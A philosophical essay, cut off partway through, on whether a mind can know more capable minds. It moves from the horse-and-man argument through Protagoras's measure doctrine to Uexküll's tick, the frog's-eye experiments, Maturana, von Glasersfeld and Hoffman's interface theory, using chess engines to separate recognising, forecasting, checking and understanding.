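# Whether a mind can know only what its own make-up allows, and what that means for knowing more capable minds

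## The question and the argument from the horse and the man

Whether a mind can know anything beyond what its own make-up allows is an old problem in the theory of knowledge, and writers have often illustrated it with animals. A horse knows its owner's voice, his moods and when he brings the feed, but it does not know that he will sell it to pay a debt. A debt is a promise about money, and as far as anyone can tell, a horse cannot think about money or promises at all. If some other mind is more capable than people in the way that the man is more capable than the horse, people may be living among plans they cannot even think about.

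What could a person find out about a mind, or a machine, that thinks better than he does? Religious writers have asked this about God, and it now comes up about computer programs, which already beat every human player at chess.

### The argument in steps

The argument below uses two terms. A *representation* is a state inside a system that stands for something and guides how the system responds to it. When the horse hears the bucket rattle and goes to the gate, the change in its brain that sends it there represents food. A system's *organisation* is how it is built and connected, which determines what states it can be in and what can change them.

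1. The horse's organisation limits what the horse can represent.
2. Some of the man's thoughts, such as his thought about the debt, lie beyond that limit.
3. People have an organisation too, and it limits what they can represent.
4. So a mind may exist that stands to people as the man stands to the horse.
5. People can know nothing of that mind.

This argument has no known inventor, and different authors use different animals. An early example with a horse is in *An Essay on Man* (1733–34), where the English poet Alexander Pope wrote that man will comprehend his own "use and end" when the "proud steed" knows why its rider holds it back or drives it over the plains. Pope's point is slightly different, since he is writing more about the purpose of human life than about the contents of a higher mind. He probably wasn't the first to make the comparison. A chapter on the poem from Open Book Publishers,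 also called *An Essay on Man*, describes the poem's ideas as gathered from classical, scientific, theological and philosophical sources.

The philosopher John Locke had already used a worm as his example in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), where he also gave a reason to think that people have limits they cannot detect themselves. He argued that if people had only four senses, nobody could have imagined the qualities that the fifth reveals, so people with five cannot rule out that creatures elsewhere in the universe have a sixth or an eighth. More recently, Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, made a statistical argument that humans very likely have such limits because every other species does, an inference he calls "admittedly crude".

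### Why the last step fails

The first four steps are reasonable, provided that "may exist" in the fourth is read only as a claim of possibility. The fifth does not follow from them. The horse's case shows that there is at least one fact about the man that the horse cannot know, but the conclusion is that people can know nothing about the greater mind. If K(x) means "the weaker mind can know fact x about the stronger one", the premises support ∃x ¬K(x), while the conclusion requires ∀x ¬K(x).

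The horse is the counterexample, since it can tell this man from other men and a good day from a bad one, and it is at the gate before he arrives. If the comparison holds, we should expect people to know roughly as much about the greater mind as a horse knows about its owner, which is patchy and shallow but far from nothing.

Locke came close to asserting total ignorance when he wrote that people may know as little of other intelligent beings as "a worm shut up in one drawer of a cabinet" knows of a man's senses or understanding. The comparison seems right mainly because a worm in a drawer has no dealings with the man, and the claim stops being plausible if the animal is a horse or a dog. In *Selections From the Writings of ‘Abdu’l-Bahá*, ‘Abdu’l-Bahá, an early leader of the Bahá'í Faith, stated the principle in general form. He held that the higher plane understands the lower but "no lower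 degree can ever comprehend a higher", and he applied this at every level from minerals to God. His principle is about *comprehending* a higher nature, so it could be true of every horse even though horses know when to expect oats from people.

Charles Darwin made the comparison with a dog, in a letter to the botanist Asa Gray dated 22 May 1860 and published by the Darwin Correspondence Project. He explained that he could neither see a benevolent design in nature nor put everything down to brute force. He felt the subject was too profound for the human intellect: "A dog might as well speculate on the mind ..." Yet a few lines earlier he had told Gray that he leaned towards designed laws, with the details left to chance. He seems to have meant that we should have little confidence in such speculation, which is much easier to defend than the claim that we shouldn't speculate at all.

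The American philosopher and psychologist William James gave the version that comes closest to getting the inference right. At the end of *Pragmatism*, a book of lectures from 1906, he wrote that he did not believe human experience to be the highest there is. He thought people probably stand to the whole universe as dogs and cats stand to human life. The pets live in our drawing-rooms and libraries and take part in scenes "of whose significance they have no inkling". They are present for a
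small part of human history and cannot understand how it begins or ends. James added a point that the pessimistic versions leave out, which is that many of a dog's ideals coincide with its owner's, and the dog has daily proof of it. He thought people, too, may reasonably believe in higher powers that work towards ends like their own.

The last step in James's argument is the weak one. A dog has years of meals and walks as evidence, but the human evidence he offered for the higher powers is religious experience, and his critics would dispute whether that puts anybody in contact with anything. The horse shows a second difficulty better than the library cat does, because its interests really do coincide with the man's every day until the debt falls due.

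That suggests replacing the fifth step with a more careful conclusion, that people might know a good deal about a greater mind and still miss the thing that matters most to them. Pope also illustrates this, with a lamb that eats to the last and licks the hand that is about to kill it. The lamb is right that the hand was kind in the past, but it lacks the one idea it would need to see that the past was a poor guide.

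The lamb also has no sign that it lacks anything, which troubles David Wolpert, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. The institute's website carries an excerpt from his September 2022 essay, in which he suspects that his dog, which can sit on command and fetch a ball, cannot imagine that the metal can holding its food consists of processed rocks. He suspects it also cannot imagine that machines made from the same sort of rocks draw the white lines in the sky, or that those machines look small only because they are so high up. Wolpert then asks whether the dog could ever know that such ideas *exist*. A student who cannot follow a physics lecture at least knows that there is a lecture, whereas the dog sees the can every day and presumably doesn't notice that there is anything it fails to understand.

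Unlike his dog, though, Wolpert can wonder about concepts that he will never have, as his own question shows. Nothing suggests that the dog does this. Wondering doesn't give Wolpert any of the missing concepts, but it lets him look for signs of them, which already puts him in a better position than the lamb.

### Three readings of one sentence

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the claim that *a system can only represent what its organisation permits*, which sounds indisputable. The claim has at least three possible meanings, some far stronger than others.

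The claim that a mind can know only what its own make-up allows can be read as a truism. If a horse represents something, its make-up evidently allows it to. Read this way, the claim is true of every system and rules out nothing in particular, just as "a bottle holds only what it can hold" does not specify the bottle's size. A child who cannot do algebra at four but can at fourteen is no exception, because a child's make-up includes the ways in which teaching can change the child.

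The claim can also be that the limit is fixed, so that there are particular things the system will never represent, however long it learns and whatever teachers or tools it has. This is very believable for the horse and the debt. It needs separate evidence for people, because they write things down, build instruments and invent notations. Wolpert thinks it is unclear whether these have added any wholly new ability or only enlarged the old ones.

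The sentence can also be read as a relativist claim that nothing beyond the limit is *real* for that system. On this view the horse's world contains no debts, so the debt isn't hidden from it. The most famous forerunner of this view is the claim by Protagoras, a Greek thinker of the fifth century BC, that man is the measure of all things.

The relativist claim does not fit the argument from the horse, which depends on the debt being real and affecting the horse anyway, when a stranger arrives with a trailer. Someone who held that nothing beyond human limits is real for humans could also hardly warn other humans about a mind beyond those limits. The truism does not support the argument either, because it puts nothing out of anyone's reach. The argument depends on the claim that human thought has a fixed limit. The danger is that a reader who accepts the truism, as anyone would, will accept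 the fixed limit too, without noticing that nobody has yet given a reason for it.

### Four things one might manage with a more capable mind

The word "knowing" is too coarse for this subject because knowing a mind can mean any of four separate achievements. Chess illustrates them well because chess programs, which players call engines, have long been stronger than any person.

*Recognising* means realising that another mind is more capable than one's own. A club player who loses twenty games in a row to an engine recognises this from the scores alone.

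*Forecasting results* means predicting what a mind will bring about without predicting the steps it will take. The same player can safely bet on the engine before the twenty-first game, though he couldn't name its first ten moves.

*Checking* is testing whether a particular answer is right when one could not have found it oneself. For example, a chess engine shows a player a forced checkmate in three moves that he would never have seen. He can still set up the board, try each defence and confirm that it loses.

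*Understanding* requires much more, because one must grasp the concepts and reasons a mind used to reach its answer well enough to use them oneself. Suppose the engine gives up a rook for no visible gain. After an evening's study, the player sees that giving up the rook opened a line to the enemy king, and the next week he wins a game with the same idea.

Forecasting a result, checking it and following the moves are separate abilities in practice, and endgame databases are the clearest example. These databases record the true result, with perfect play, of positions with only a few pieces left. Tim Krabbé reports in his chess diary, on the page *Rook handling* (2005), that Lewis Stiller discovered a win of 243 moves with rook and knight against two knights, and that Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval broke his record fifteen years later with a win of 290. A grandmaster who looks at Stiller's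 position can forecast the result with complete confidence, but he can't check it by hand, as he could a mate in three, because there are far too many defences. He also follows the moves hardly better than a beginner does.

The grandmaster's predicament differs from the horse's because people know how such a database is made: a program works backwards from finished positions, one move at a time, until it has covered everything. The grandmaster lacks a shorter reason for the moves that he could use in another game, and there may not be one. So when a person fails to understand a superior answer, the cause may be the person's own limits, or there may be no underlying idea to understand.

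Of these four achievements, the horse does fairly well at forecasting and very badly at understanding. Whether it recognises the man as more capable than itself is less obvious, and is a question for experiments with real horses. The argument concludes that people can know *nothing* of a greater mind, which denies all four achievements. But its premises cast doubt at most on understanding and on the forecasts and checks that depend on it.

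### More capable at what?

So far the man has stood "above" the horse, as if minds could be ranked on a single scale. Older versions of the argument openly rely on such a ranking. Pope wrote of a "vast chain of being" that runs from God down through man to the insects. He knew that animals outdo people in some ways, and praised the spider's touch and the bee's ability to find healing dew, but he still ranked man higher, asking whether human reason isn't "all these pow'rs in one".

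Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, deny this in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are many kinds of goals and environments, and a creature can be excellent with some and hopeless with others. To measure intelligence with a single number, someone must sort the tasks into types and decide how much each type counts, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to do either. For any scoring scheme, another that is about as plausible gives a very different result.

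The weight given to each ability can change which animal ranks higher, even when the animals themselves stay the same. In an invented example, the man scores 9 for keeping accounts and 1 for telling things by smell, while the horse scores 0 and 6. If both abilities count equally, the man wins by 10 to 6. If smell counts four times as much, the horse wins by 24 to 13.

Here, one mind is *more capable* than another if it reaches correct answers or its own goals more reliably *over a stated range of tasks*. A chess engine is more capable than any grandmaster at chess but, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark, could not find its way to city hall.

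This weakens the argument from the horse by removing the assumption that a mind which beats people at one thing beats them at everything. It doesn't rule out a mind that beats them at nearly everything they care about, which would come out ahead under almost any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a mind is much less likely than one with a mixture of superhuman strengths and odd gaps, as long as machines differ from people in their basic design. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering and doesn't follow from their definition.

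Their other point, by contrast, suggests that the horse is a fairly easy case. They separate *familiar* intelligence, which works and behaves much like our own, from *strange* intelligence, which does not, and they suggest that the stranger a mind is, the more easily people will fail to see what it is up to. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, and an octopus, which must feed, move about and mate as we do, is more familiar than an AI system. The horse and the man are both mammals that get hungry, tired and frightened, and much of what the horse knows about the man presumably depends on what they share. A mind that lacked these things could be less capable than a person at most tasks and still be harder for that person to know than the man is for his horse.

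## Protagoras: each perceiver as the measure of its own reality

Protagoras of Abdera (about 490–420 BC) was the most famous of the sophists, travelling teachers who taught Greeks argument and public affairs for a fee. He opened a book called *Truth* by declaring man the measure of all things, of what is and of what is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* (2020), fewer than ten authentic fragments of his writing survive, and most if not all of the ancient reports about him come from writers with polemical aims.

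The most important report is in Plato's *Theaetetus* (1921, in Harold North Fowler's translation). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* dates the dialogue to about 369 BC, some fifty years after Protagoras died. In it, Socrates questions Theaetetus, a gifted young mathematician, and his teacher Theodorus, who was a friend of Protagoras. Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is perception, and Socrates replies that Protagoras used to say the same thing in different words.

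### Why neither person is wrong about the wind

Protagoras, as Plato presents him, held that a thing *is* a certain way for a person if and only if it *appears* that way to that person. Scholars call this the *measure doctrine*. If two people stand in the same wind and only one feels cold, the wind is cold for that person and not cold for the other. Neither is mistaken on this view, whereas one of them would have to be if the wind were either cold or not cold in itself.

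On this view, "cold" is incomplete until one adds "for her" or "for him", much as "on the left" is incomplete until one knows which way somebody is facing. Two walkers who disagree about whether the church is on the left can both be right. But the walkers can check a map to see why, and Protagoras's view allows no equivalent, because if one of the two people in the wind fetches a thermometer, its reading is one more thing that appears to somebody.

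Plato gives Protagoras a theory of perception to go with the rule, though the rule does not depend on it. In this theory, a taste arises when wine and a tongue act on each other, so the same wine is sweet to Socrates when he is healthy and bitter when he is ill. Neither tongue is faulty, since each taste comes from a different interaction. Prokopaki (2023), in *Understanding the Threat of Relativism in the Theaetetus of Plato*, thinks Plato almost certainly invented this theory for the dialogue.

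Plato, Aristotle and the later sceptic Sextus Empiricus all took "man" to mean each individual person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the doctrine covers opinions and value judgements as well as sensations. It also argues that Protagoras did not make people the measure of whether outside things exist. On this reading, when a wind blows on two people, each is the measure only of what the wind is like.

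If nobody is ever mistaken, it is hard to see why anyone would need a teacher, yet Protagoras charged high fees for teaching. Plato has him answer with the example of a sick man whose food tastes bitter. The food really is bitter for that man, and it would make no sense for a doctor to tell him otherwise. Instead, the doctor gives him a drug that makes the food taste pleasant. A sophist does the same for the soul with words, a farmer does it for sickly plants, and a good orator makes beneficial things seem just to a city in place of harmful ones. The new appearances are better than the old, "but in no wise truer". As Keeling (2020) explains in *Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions*, this separates wisdom from knowledge. Everyone knows equally well how things are for them, but only a few people can improve how things are for others.

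Many scholars doubt that the historical Protagoras held this view of wisdom, because it seems to fit badly with his doctrine. Keeling takes no position on this. Whether or not the view was his, it makes the doctrine much harder to dismiss, because a Protagorean can now agree that some minds are more capable than others and deny only that the more capable ones are closer to the truth.

### From persons to species

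The wind example doesn't depend on both perceivers being human. Hay smells like food to a horse and like dust to the man who carries it, and a Protagorean will say that each is right about the hay as it is for him. Perceivers of different species presumably differ more than two people do, so the doctrine ought to apply to them with more force. Three other writers also used animals to show how a creature's make-up shapes what it takes to be real, but none of them reached quite the same conclusion as Protagoras.

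Xenophanes of Colophon, a travelling poet born about eighty years before Protagoras, observed that Thracians picture their gods with blue eyes and red hair, while Ethiopians picture theirs as dark and snub-nosed. If horses, oxen and lions had hands and could draw, he said, horses would draw gods that looked like horses. He believed in one greatest god, unlike mortals in body and thought, so he considered all of these pictures wrong, even for those who held them. He also thought that no human being has certain knowledge of the gods, although people who search come to understand more over time.

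Xenophanes' example supports less than he wanted. If horses would draw a horse-god whatever the gods were like, their drawing is no evidence about the gods. That doesn't show that the drawing is false, and he needed some other reason for his own account of the greatest god.

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician who wrote around AD 200, collected ten *modes*, or patterns of argument, meant to make people suspend judgement. The first, in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, concerns differences between animals. Goats and cats have slit pupils and people have round ones, so they probably don't see things alike. People enjoy perfume that beetles and bees cannot bear. Sea water is unpleasant and even poisonous for people to drink, but fish live in it. Sextus argued that human beings can't decide which animal perceives a thing as it really is, because they are a party to the dispute and need a judge themselves.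 He concluded that we can report how a thing appears to us, but should suspend judgement about what it is by nature.

Protagoras inferred from the same disagreement that both sides are right, while Sextus inferred that we cannot tell whether either is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sceptics such as Sextus refused to be associated with Protagoras and regarded him as a dogmatist. That is understandable, because anyone who holds that every appearance is true is claiming a great deal about how things are.

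The sea water is a weaker example than the perfume. People can observe that fish thrive in the sea and that sailors who drink from it get ill, without experiencing it as a fish does. They can discover such facts about other species from outside, without a neutral judge of how the water tastes.

Ludwig Feuerbach, a German philosopher, came closest to treating each species as the measure of its own reality. In *The Essence of Christianity* (1841), he argued that each being's own nature is the highest measure it has. If a bird had an idea of God, the god would have wings, because a bird knows nothing better than flying. Feuerbach added that a limited creature doesn't experience its understanding as limited and is quite content with it. In his view, when people imagine supposedly higher beings, they give them qualities taken from human nature. He concluded that what people worship as God is human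 nature itself, which they have mistaken for a separate being.

Of the three, only Feuerbach holds that a creature's nature limits what it can conceive, so his version is the most relevant to more capable minds. He may well be right that people build everything they imagine from human materials, but those materials include comparisons. A chess player who thinks "it plays better than I do" is thinking of something above his own level, using only ideas he already had.

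### The pig, the baboon and the tadpole

Plato's Socrates first ridicules the doctrine. He says he likes it in general but wonders why Protagoras didn't open his book by saying that a pig or a dog-faced baboon is the measure of all things, since any creature that has sensations seems to qualify. If so, Protagoras, whom people revered like a god for his wisdom, was no wiser than a tadpole, and young Theaetetus is already as wise as the gods.

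Socrates then has Protagoras object that this is playing to the crowd. People dislike hearing that a man is no better a judge than a baboon, but nobody has proved it false. Keeling also finds a gap in the reasoning. Socrates moves from the claim that all creatures are equal in knowledge to the claim that they are equal in wisdom. Protagoras can reject that step because he takes wisdom to be a skill at improving others, which a doctor has and a tadpole lacks. So the ridicule shows that the doctrine extends to animals, and a consistent Protagorean can accept that.

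### Does the doctrine refute itself?

The second objection is the famous one. Most people believe that others can be ignorant and hold false opinions. In war, in illness and in storms at sea they look for someone who knows more than they do. So most people think the measure doctrine is false. Socrates argues as follows:

1. Protagoras holds that everyone's opinions are true.
2. His opponents hold the opinion that his doctrine is false.
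3. So Protagoras must grant that their opinion is true.
4. So he must grant that his doctrine is false.

Protagoras, however, held that what appears to a person is true *for that person*. With that qualifier restored, the third step establishes only that the doctrine is false for his opponents. It can still be true for Protagoras, so the fourth step does not follow.

Prokopaki sorts the modern readings of the passage into three camps. Gregory Vlastos and others hold that the argument fails because Socrates drops the qualifier. Myles Burnyeat tried to rebuild the argument with the qualifier in place. He pointed out that Protagoras offers the doctrine as a theory of truth for everybody. If it is false for his opponents, then they are not measures, and believing something isn't enough to make it true for them. Since everyone except Protagoras rejects the doctrine, he has to concede this about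 each of them, and he ends up denying that people are measures at all.

A defender of Protagoras can still ask for whom it is true that the opponents are not measures. If it is true only for the opponents themselves, the contradiction disappears again. Prokopaki mentions that a defender could also exempt the doctrine from its own rule.

The remaining camp, led by Edward Lee, thinks that looking for a strict contradiction misses the problem. They argue that if Protagoras answers every objection with "that is only true for you", he is no longer taking part in a discussion. Lee compares him to a chess player who moves a piece but won't take his hand off it. Prokopaki agrees with Lee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution, and says that adding "for you" risks solipsism, in which each person is confined to his own truths.

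The qualifier seems to save Protagoras from contradiction but leave him with nothing to tell people who disagree with him. That would embarrass a teacher, but it doesn't refute him. Plato seems to have recognized this, since his Socrates imagines Protagoras's head popping up out of the ground, showing Socrates and his companions to be fools, and then sinking again and running away.

A more modest version of the doctrine, considered later in the conversation, holds that things are hot, dry, sweet and so on for each person as they appear to that person. But it allows that one person can know better than another about health, since not every woman, child or beast knows what will cure it.

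### The argument from the future

Plato's last argument against Protagoras starts from the laws that cities make because they expect them to be advantageous later. Cities are often wrong about this. Socrates then asks whether a person who is the measure of what he feels now is also the measure of what he will feel. A patient believes that he is about to get a fever, and a doctor believes that he is not. Socrates asks which of them will turn out to be right, or whether both will, so that the man is feverish for himself but not for the doctor. Theodorus calls the last suggestion ridiculous.

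Plato does not explain why it is ridiculous, and after the self-refutation argument a reader may suspect that he has lost the qualifier again. This time it can stay in. Suppose that the patient expects to feel hot tomorrow, and that when tomorrow comes he feels cool. The measure doctrine then gives two results:

1. Today it seems to the patient that he will be hot tomorrow, so it is true for him that he will be hot tomorrow.
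2. Tomorrow he feels cool, so it is true for him that he is not hot.

Both results are about the same man at the same hour, and both are "for him", so they cannot both be true. Showing this requires neither the doctor's opinion nor any other standard outside the patient, because his own experience on the second day overturns his forecast from the first. Keeling quotes the scholar John Cooper, who made the similar point that a judgement about the future is confirmed by a later judgement about the present, not by anything private to the man when he makes it.

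Keeling reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, which starts from Protagoras's belief in experts. In the example, a novice expects a wine to taste dry to him, while a vintner expects him to find it sweet. If each forecast is true for the person who makes it, the wine will taste dry to the novice, so the vintner has not helped him and is no expert. If instead her opinion settles how the wine will taste to him, his own forecast was false. His original forecast was also false if she persuades him beforehand to expect sweetness and he then tastes it. Either there are no experts or people have some false beliefs about their own future experience, and Protagoras could not accept either conclusion.

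He has two replies worth considering. One is that people change so completely from moment to moment that the man who wakes up tomorrow is a different perceiver. Today's forecast and tomorrow's coolness are then true for different men, so they don't conflict. This blocks the argument but has severe consequences. No doctor could tell a patient anything about how that patient will feel, and the patient would have no reason to ask, since the feelings will be someone else's.

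The other reply is that "better" is relative, so Socrates has no right to assume that the doctor's result is an improvement. Keeling answers that the examples don't assume this. Even if the patient is the sole judge of whether he has improved, the doctor must predict his experience to bring about what he will count as an improvement, and where their predictions differ, hers must be more accurate.

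Keeling accepts that a Protagorean who gave up on expertise altogether could maintain the view. The real Protagoras could not do so. Socrates asks whether Protagoras could judge better than a layman which speeches would persuade that layman in court. Theodorus remembers Protagoras claiming emphatically that he was better at this than everyone else, and nobody would have paid his fees without that claim.

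The argument does not refute Protagoras's doctrine about what people feel at the moment they feel it. Plato concedes that this part is much harder to attack, and Cooper agrees that if any part of the doctrine is worth keeping, it is the part about immediate sense perception. The argument itself relies on this part, because it assumes that a patient can tell whether he feels hot.

### How a patient can recognise a better doctor

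Plato wanted to show that one person can be wiser than another, and in doing so he also described how the less wise person can find this out. A patient and a doctor each predict today what the patient will experience tomorrow. The next day, the patient can compare both predictions with how he feels, without knowing any medicine or taking the doctor's word for the result.

Plato's musical example shows this more clearly. A musician can judge better than a gymnastics trainer whether a piece nobody has played yet will sound in tune, and Socrates adds that he means in tune to the trainer himself. In the terms used for chess players and engines, the trainer can recognise the musician's superiority, and check each forecast by listening, even if he doesn't understand music.

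A single success proves little. If a doctor and a patient disagree about ten yes-or-no questions and the doctor is right every time, somebody tossing a coin would match her about once in a thousand attempts. Her record is good evidence if the patient chose her beforehand, but poor evidence if he picked the best record from a thousand doctors, since we would expect luck alone to produce about one like it. The patient also needs to have disagreed with her, or at least had no opinion, because forecasts he already expected give him no reason to rank her above himself. A run of wins at chess can serve the same purpose as a run of forecasts.

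Such a record covers only the matters in which the patient has tested the doctor. Plato prefers the vintner's judgement to the lyre-player's on wine, and the musician's to the trainer's on tuning, and Keeling concludes that expertise in one field does not guarantee expertise in another. A good record also does not show goodwill. A juror could confirm Protagoras's skill at foreseeing what will persuade a jury by noticing how often he himself had been persuaded, but he would not learn from this whether the speeches were honest.

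The more serious limit is that the outcome has to be something the observer can perceive. The patient can confirm that he has no fever. If the doctor adds that the danger came from his liver, he cannot confirm that in the same way, however often she has been right about fevers. He may reasonably believe her, because someone who predicts fevers so well probably understands what causes them. But this is a further inference, and people have often made successful forecasts from wrong theories. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe predicted eclipses quite well.

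The same description fits the horse. Suppose, generously, that it could remember a forecast until the day came. It could test "a stranger will lead you away on Friday", because on Friday it would see the stranger and feel the rope, but it could not test "the sale will pay off the debt", because nothing it will ever see, hear or smell would count as the debt being paid.

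## The biological version: an organism's nervous system sets its world

The horse's trouble with debts presumably comes from its senses and brain, which Protagoras had no means of studying. Twentieth-century biologists could study senses and brains, and after work on ticks, frogs and pigeons, some of them concluded that every animal, including humans, lives in a world determined by its own body. If they are right, there is a reason to think that human thought has a fixed limit, which the argument from the horse did not provide.

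### The tick's three cues

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), the Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll used *Umwelt*, the ordinary German word for "environment", to mean the part of an animal's surroundings that it can sense and act on. His best-known example is the female tick, which has no eyes and cannot hear. After mating, she climbs to the tip of a twig, guided by the light on her skin. She hangs there until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, and then she lets go. If she lands on a mammal, the touch of its hairs sets her running about until she reaches a warm, bare patch, where she bores in and drinks. If she lands on something cold, she has missed and must climb again. After feeding, she drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

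*A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, an older English translation of the same book, mentions experiments in which ticks bored through artificial membranes and drank any liquid of the right temperature. A tick therefore lives on blood without being able to tell that it is blood.

Each stage is a loop in which a cue causes an action, and the action replaces that cue with another. The smell makes the tick fall, the fall brings her into contact with hair, and the contact replaces the smell as her cue. Warmth then replaces the contact. Uexküll called this loop the *functional cycle*. An animal's Umwelt therefore depends on what it can do as well as what it can sense. A passing deer has a colour, an age and perhaps a limp, but only its smell, hair and warmth make any difference to the tick. Uexküll thought this poverty of perception was useful, because a tick needs to act with certainty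 more than it needs to perceive the forest in detail.

He also concluded, much more broadly, that it is an illusion to believe in one world, with one space and one time, that contains all living beings. The tick is poor evidence for this, because the example depends on a deer that exists for more than one creature. Her three cues lead her to a meal only because the animal that smells of butyric acid is also hairy and warm, and the deer has all three properties whether or not a tick can represent a deer.

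### What the frog's eye sends to its brain

Uexküll worked out the tick's Umwelt mostly from its behaviour. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues at MIT instead recorded electrical activity from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve. Earlier researchers had tested such fibres with small spots of light, but the MIT group suspected this was the wrong test. They compared the eye to a man who watches clouds and reports them in code to a weather station. Flashing lights at him would not teach anyone his code.

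So they showed the frog things it might eat or flee from, as well as geometrical shapes. The frog lay still under a damp cloth, facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across, and the experimenters moved objects over the inner surface with a magnet held behind it. They found four main groups of fibre:

- Contrast fibres fire when a sharp edge moves into a small part of the view, and they keep firing if the edge stops there.
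- Convexity fibres fire at a small dark object with a curved outline, especially one that moves in jerks against its background.
- Moving-edge fibres fire at an edge only while it moves.
- Dimming fibres fire when the light falls over a wider area.

The convexity fibres impressed the group most. These fibres did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. They responded strongly when the experimenters moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but did not respond when the object was fixed to the photograph and both moved together. The group said they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

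A frog will starve to death among food that doesn't move, and the photograph suggests why. A frog's eyes do not follow prey or search for it. Even when the frog itself moves, a still fly and the grass behind it sweep across the eye more or less together, and that kind of shared movement left the convexity fibres silent. Some trace of the fly probably does reach the brain, along with traces of every blade of grass, because the contrast fibres respond to still edges, but the frog makes no use of it. Lettvin and colleagues wrote only that the frog does not seem to see stationary detail "or, at any rate, is not concerned with" it.

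They also cut the optic nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months. The fibres grew back to the regions of the brain where they had ended before, with each of the four groups in its original layer. This is good evidence that the frog inherits its way of seeing rather than learning it, and it comes as close as anything in this literature to showing a fixed limit.

This limit applies to a frog's vision, however, and mammals seem to be less rigid. Humberto Maturana's *Biology of Cognition* (1970) describes an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein in which a cat that lived in darkness, and saw light only while another cat carried it about, did not learn to guide itself by sight. A cat's ability to use its sight therefore depends partly on how it has moved.

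### Maturana's closed nervous system

Maturana, a Chilean biologist, later rejected the philosophy behind his own frog experiments. In his introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), a book with Francisco Varela, he explained that the MIT group had assumed an objective world that the frog perceived and its nerves gathered information about. He gave up this assumption after he began to study colour vision in 1964, while working on pigeons. Light of very different compositions can look identical in colour, and his team could not map the colours of the world onto the activity of nerve cells. They did better when they ignored the light and compared retinal activity with the colours a subject reports seeing. He concluded that the nervous system determines its own activity and that the outside world only triggers it.

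*Biology of Language* (Maturana, 1978) describes a *structure-determined* system as one whose own make-up fixes which states it can be in, which outside events can disturb it, and how each disturbance changes it. (Maturana's "structure" means the actual parts and the relations between them, roughly what "organisation" has meant here.) For example, a coin starts a song in a jukebox but delivers a can from a drinks machine. If the coin determined the outcome, both machines would do the same thing, and nobody could tell them apart by what they did.

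That much is hard to deny, and it is close to the truism that a system can only represent what its organisation permits. Maturana's next claim is disputable. He denies that nervous systems represent the environment or carry information about it. A thermometer is also structure-determined. It can respond to the room only by a rise or fall of its mercury, and the wallpaper has no effect on it. Yet the mercury's height is an excellent guide to the temperature, because different temperatures trigger different heights. A convexity fibre is a fair guide to small dark moving objects for the same reason. Maturana himself accepts that events in the surroundings select which of a system's possible changes takes place, and most people would call that information. He reserves the word for the observer, who can compare the thermometer with the room, but this choice of usage doesn't show that a frog's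 nerves carry no information about flies.

Maturana's best-known illustration is a pilot who lands in complete darkness by keeping his instrument readings within certain limits. When his friends congratulate him on a perfect landing, he is bewildered, because all he did was control some dials. Maturana thinks a nervous system is always in this position, and that nothing in its operation distinguishes perception from hallucination. This may be true of a single moment, but Maturana had also written that a nervous system can learn where one of its states came from by what happens alongside it, or by the result of what it does next. A thirsty man who hallucinates a stream will find out when he tries to drink from it, much as Plato's patient finds out about his fever the next day.

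### Fitting without matching

Maturana's account leaves unclear why knowledge works so well if it is not about an independent world. In *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism*, Ernst von Glasersfeld explained this by distinguishing matching from fitting. Radical constructivism is the view that knowledge orders a person's experience rather than picturing a world beyond it. New paint has to match the colour already on the wall, but a key only has to fit the lock, and burglars have keys of different shapes that open the same door. In his view, all living things are in the burglar's position, so their knowledge can work in their surroundings without matching them.

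He thought evolution works the same way. The environment kills the variants that do not fit and does not influence the rest, so an animal's survival shows only that it has not failed yet. A scientific theory's success likewise shows only that the theory has done what people expected. The real world appears only where our constructions break down, and we then have to describe the breakdown in the concepts that have just failed.

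Von Glasersfeld was right that fitting does not require resemblance, but wrong to add that success gives "no clue" to what the world is like. If there are 10,000 possible locks and each key opens ten of them, a burglar whose key turns has ruled out 9,990. Von Glasersfeld could object that nobody has a list of possible worlds to rule out, which is a reasonable reply to anyone who claims to know the world completely. Still, he agreed that the world constrains what people can successfully believe, and a constraint is a fact about the world. In *Knowing without Metaphysics* he also treated the complaint that constructivism denies reality as a gross misinterpretation, since he denied only that knowledge could resemble reality.

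### Hoffman's interface and the theorem behind it

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman defends the stronger claim that natural selection favours perceptions that do not resemble the world. *The Interface Theory of Perception* (Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, 2015) compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and sit in the corner of the screen, although the file is neither blue nor in a corner. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits that the user doesn't need to know about.

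An invented example shows how selection could produce such a thing. An animal must choose between two food supplies, each of which holds from one to eight units, with every amount equally likely. The food contains a mineral that is harmful in excess, so the payoff is highest for a middling amount:

| Units of food | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

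Suppose the animal's senses can produce only two signals. A perceiver tuned to quantity gets one signal for 1–4 units and the other for 5–8. The average payoff is 2.5 for both signals, so they don't help it choose, and it earns 2.5 on average. A perceiver tuned to payoff gets one signal for 3–6 units, worth 3.5 on average, and the other for everything else, worth 1.5. It cannot tell two units from eight, but three times out of four at least one of the supplies gives the better signal, so it earns 3.0 on average. If the number of offspring is proportional to earnings and the two kinds start out equally common, the payoff-tuned kind outnumbers the other by about 95 to 1 after twenty-five generations.

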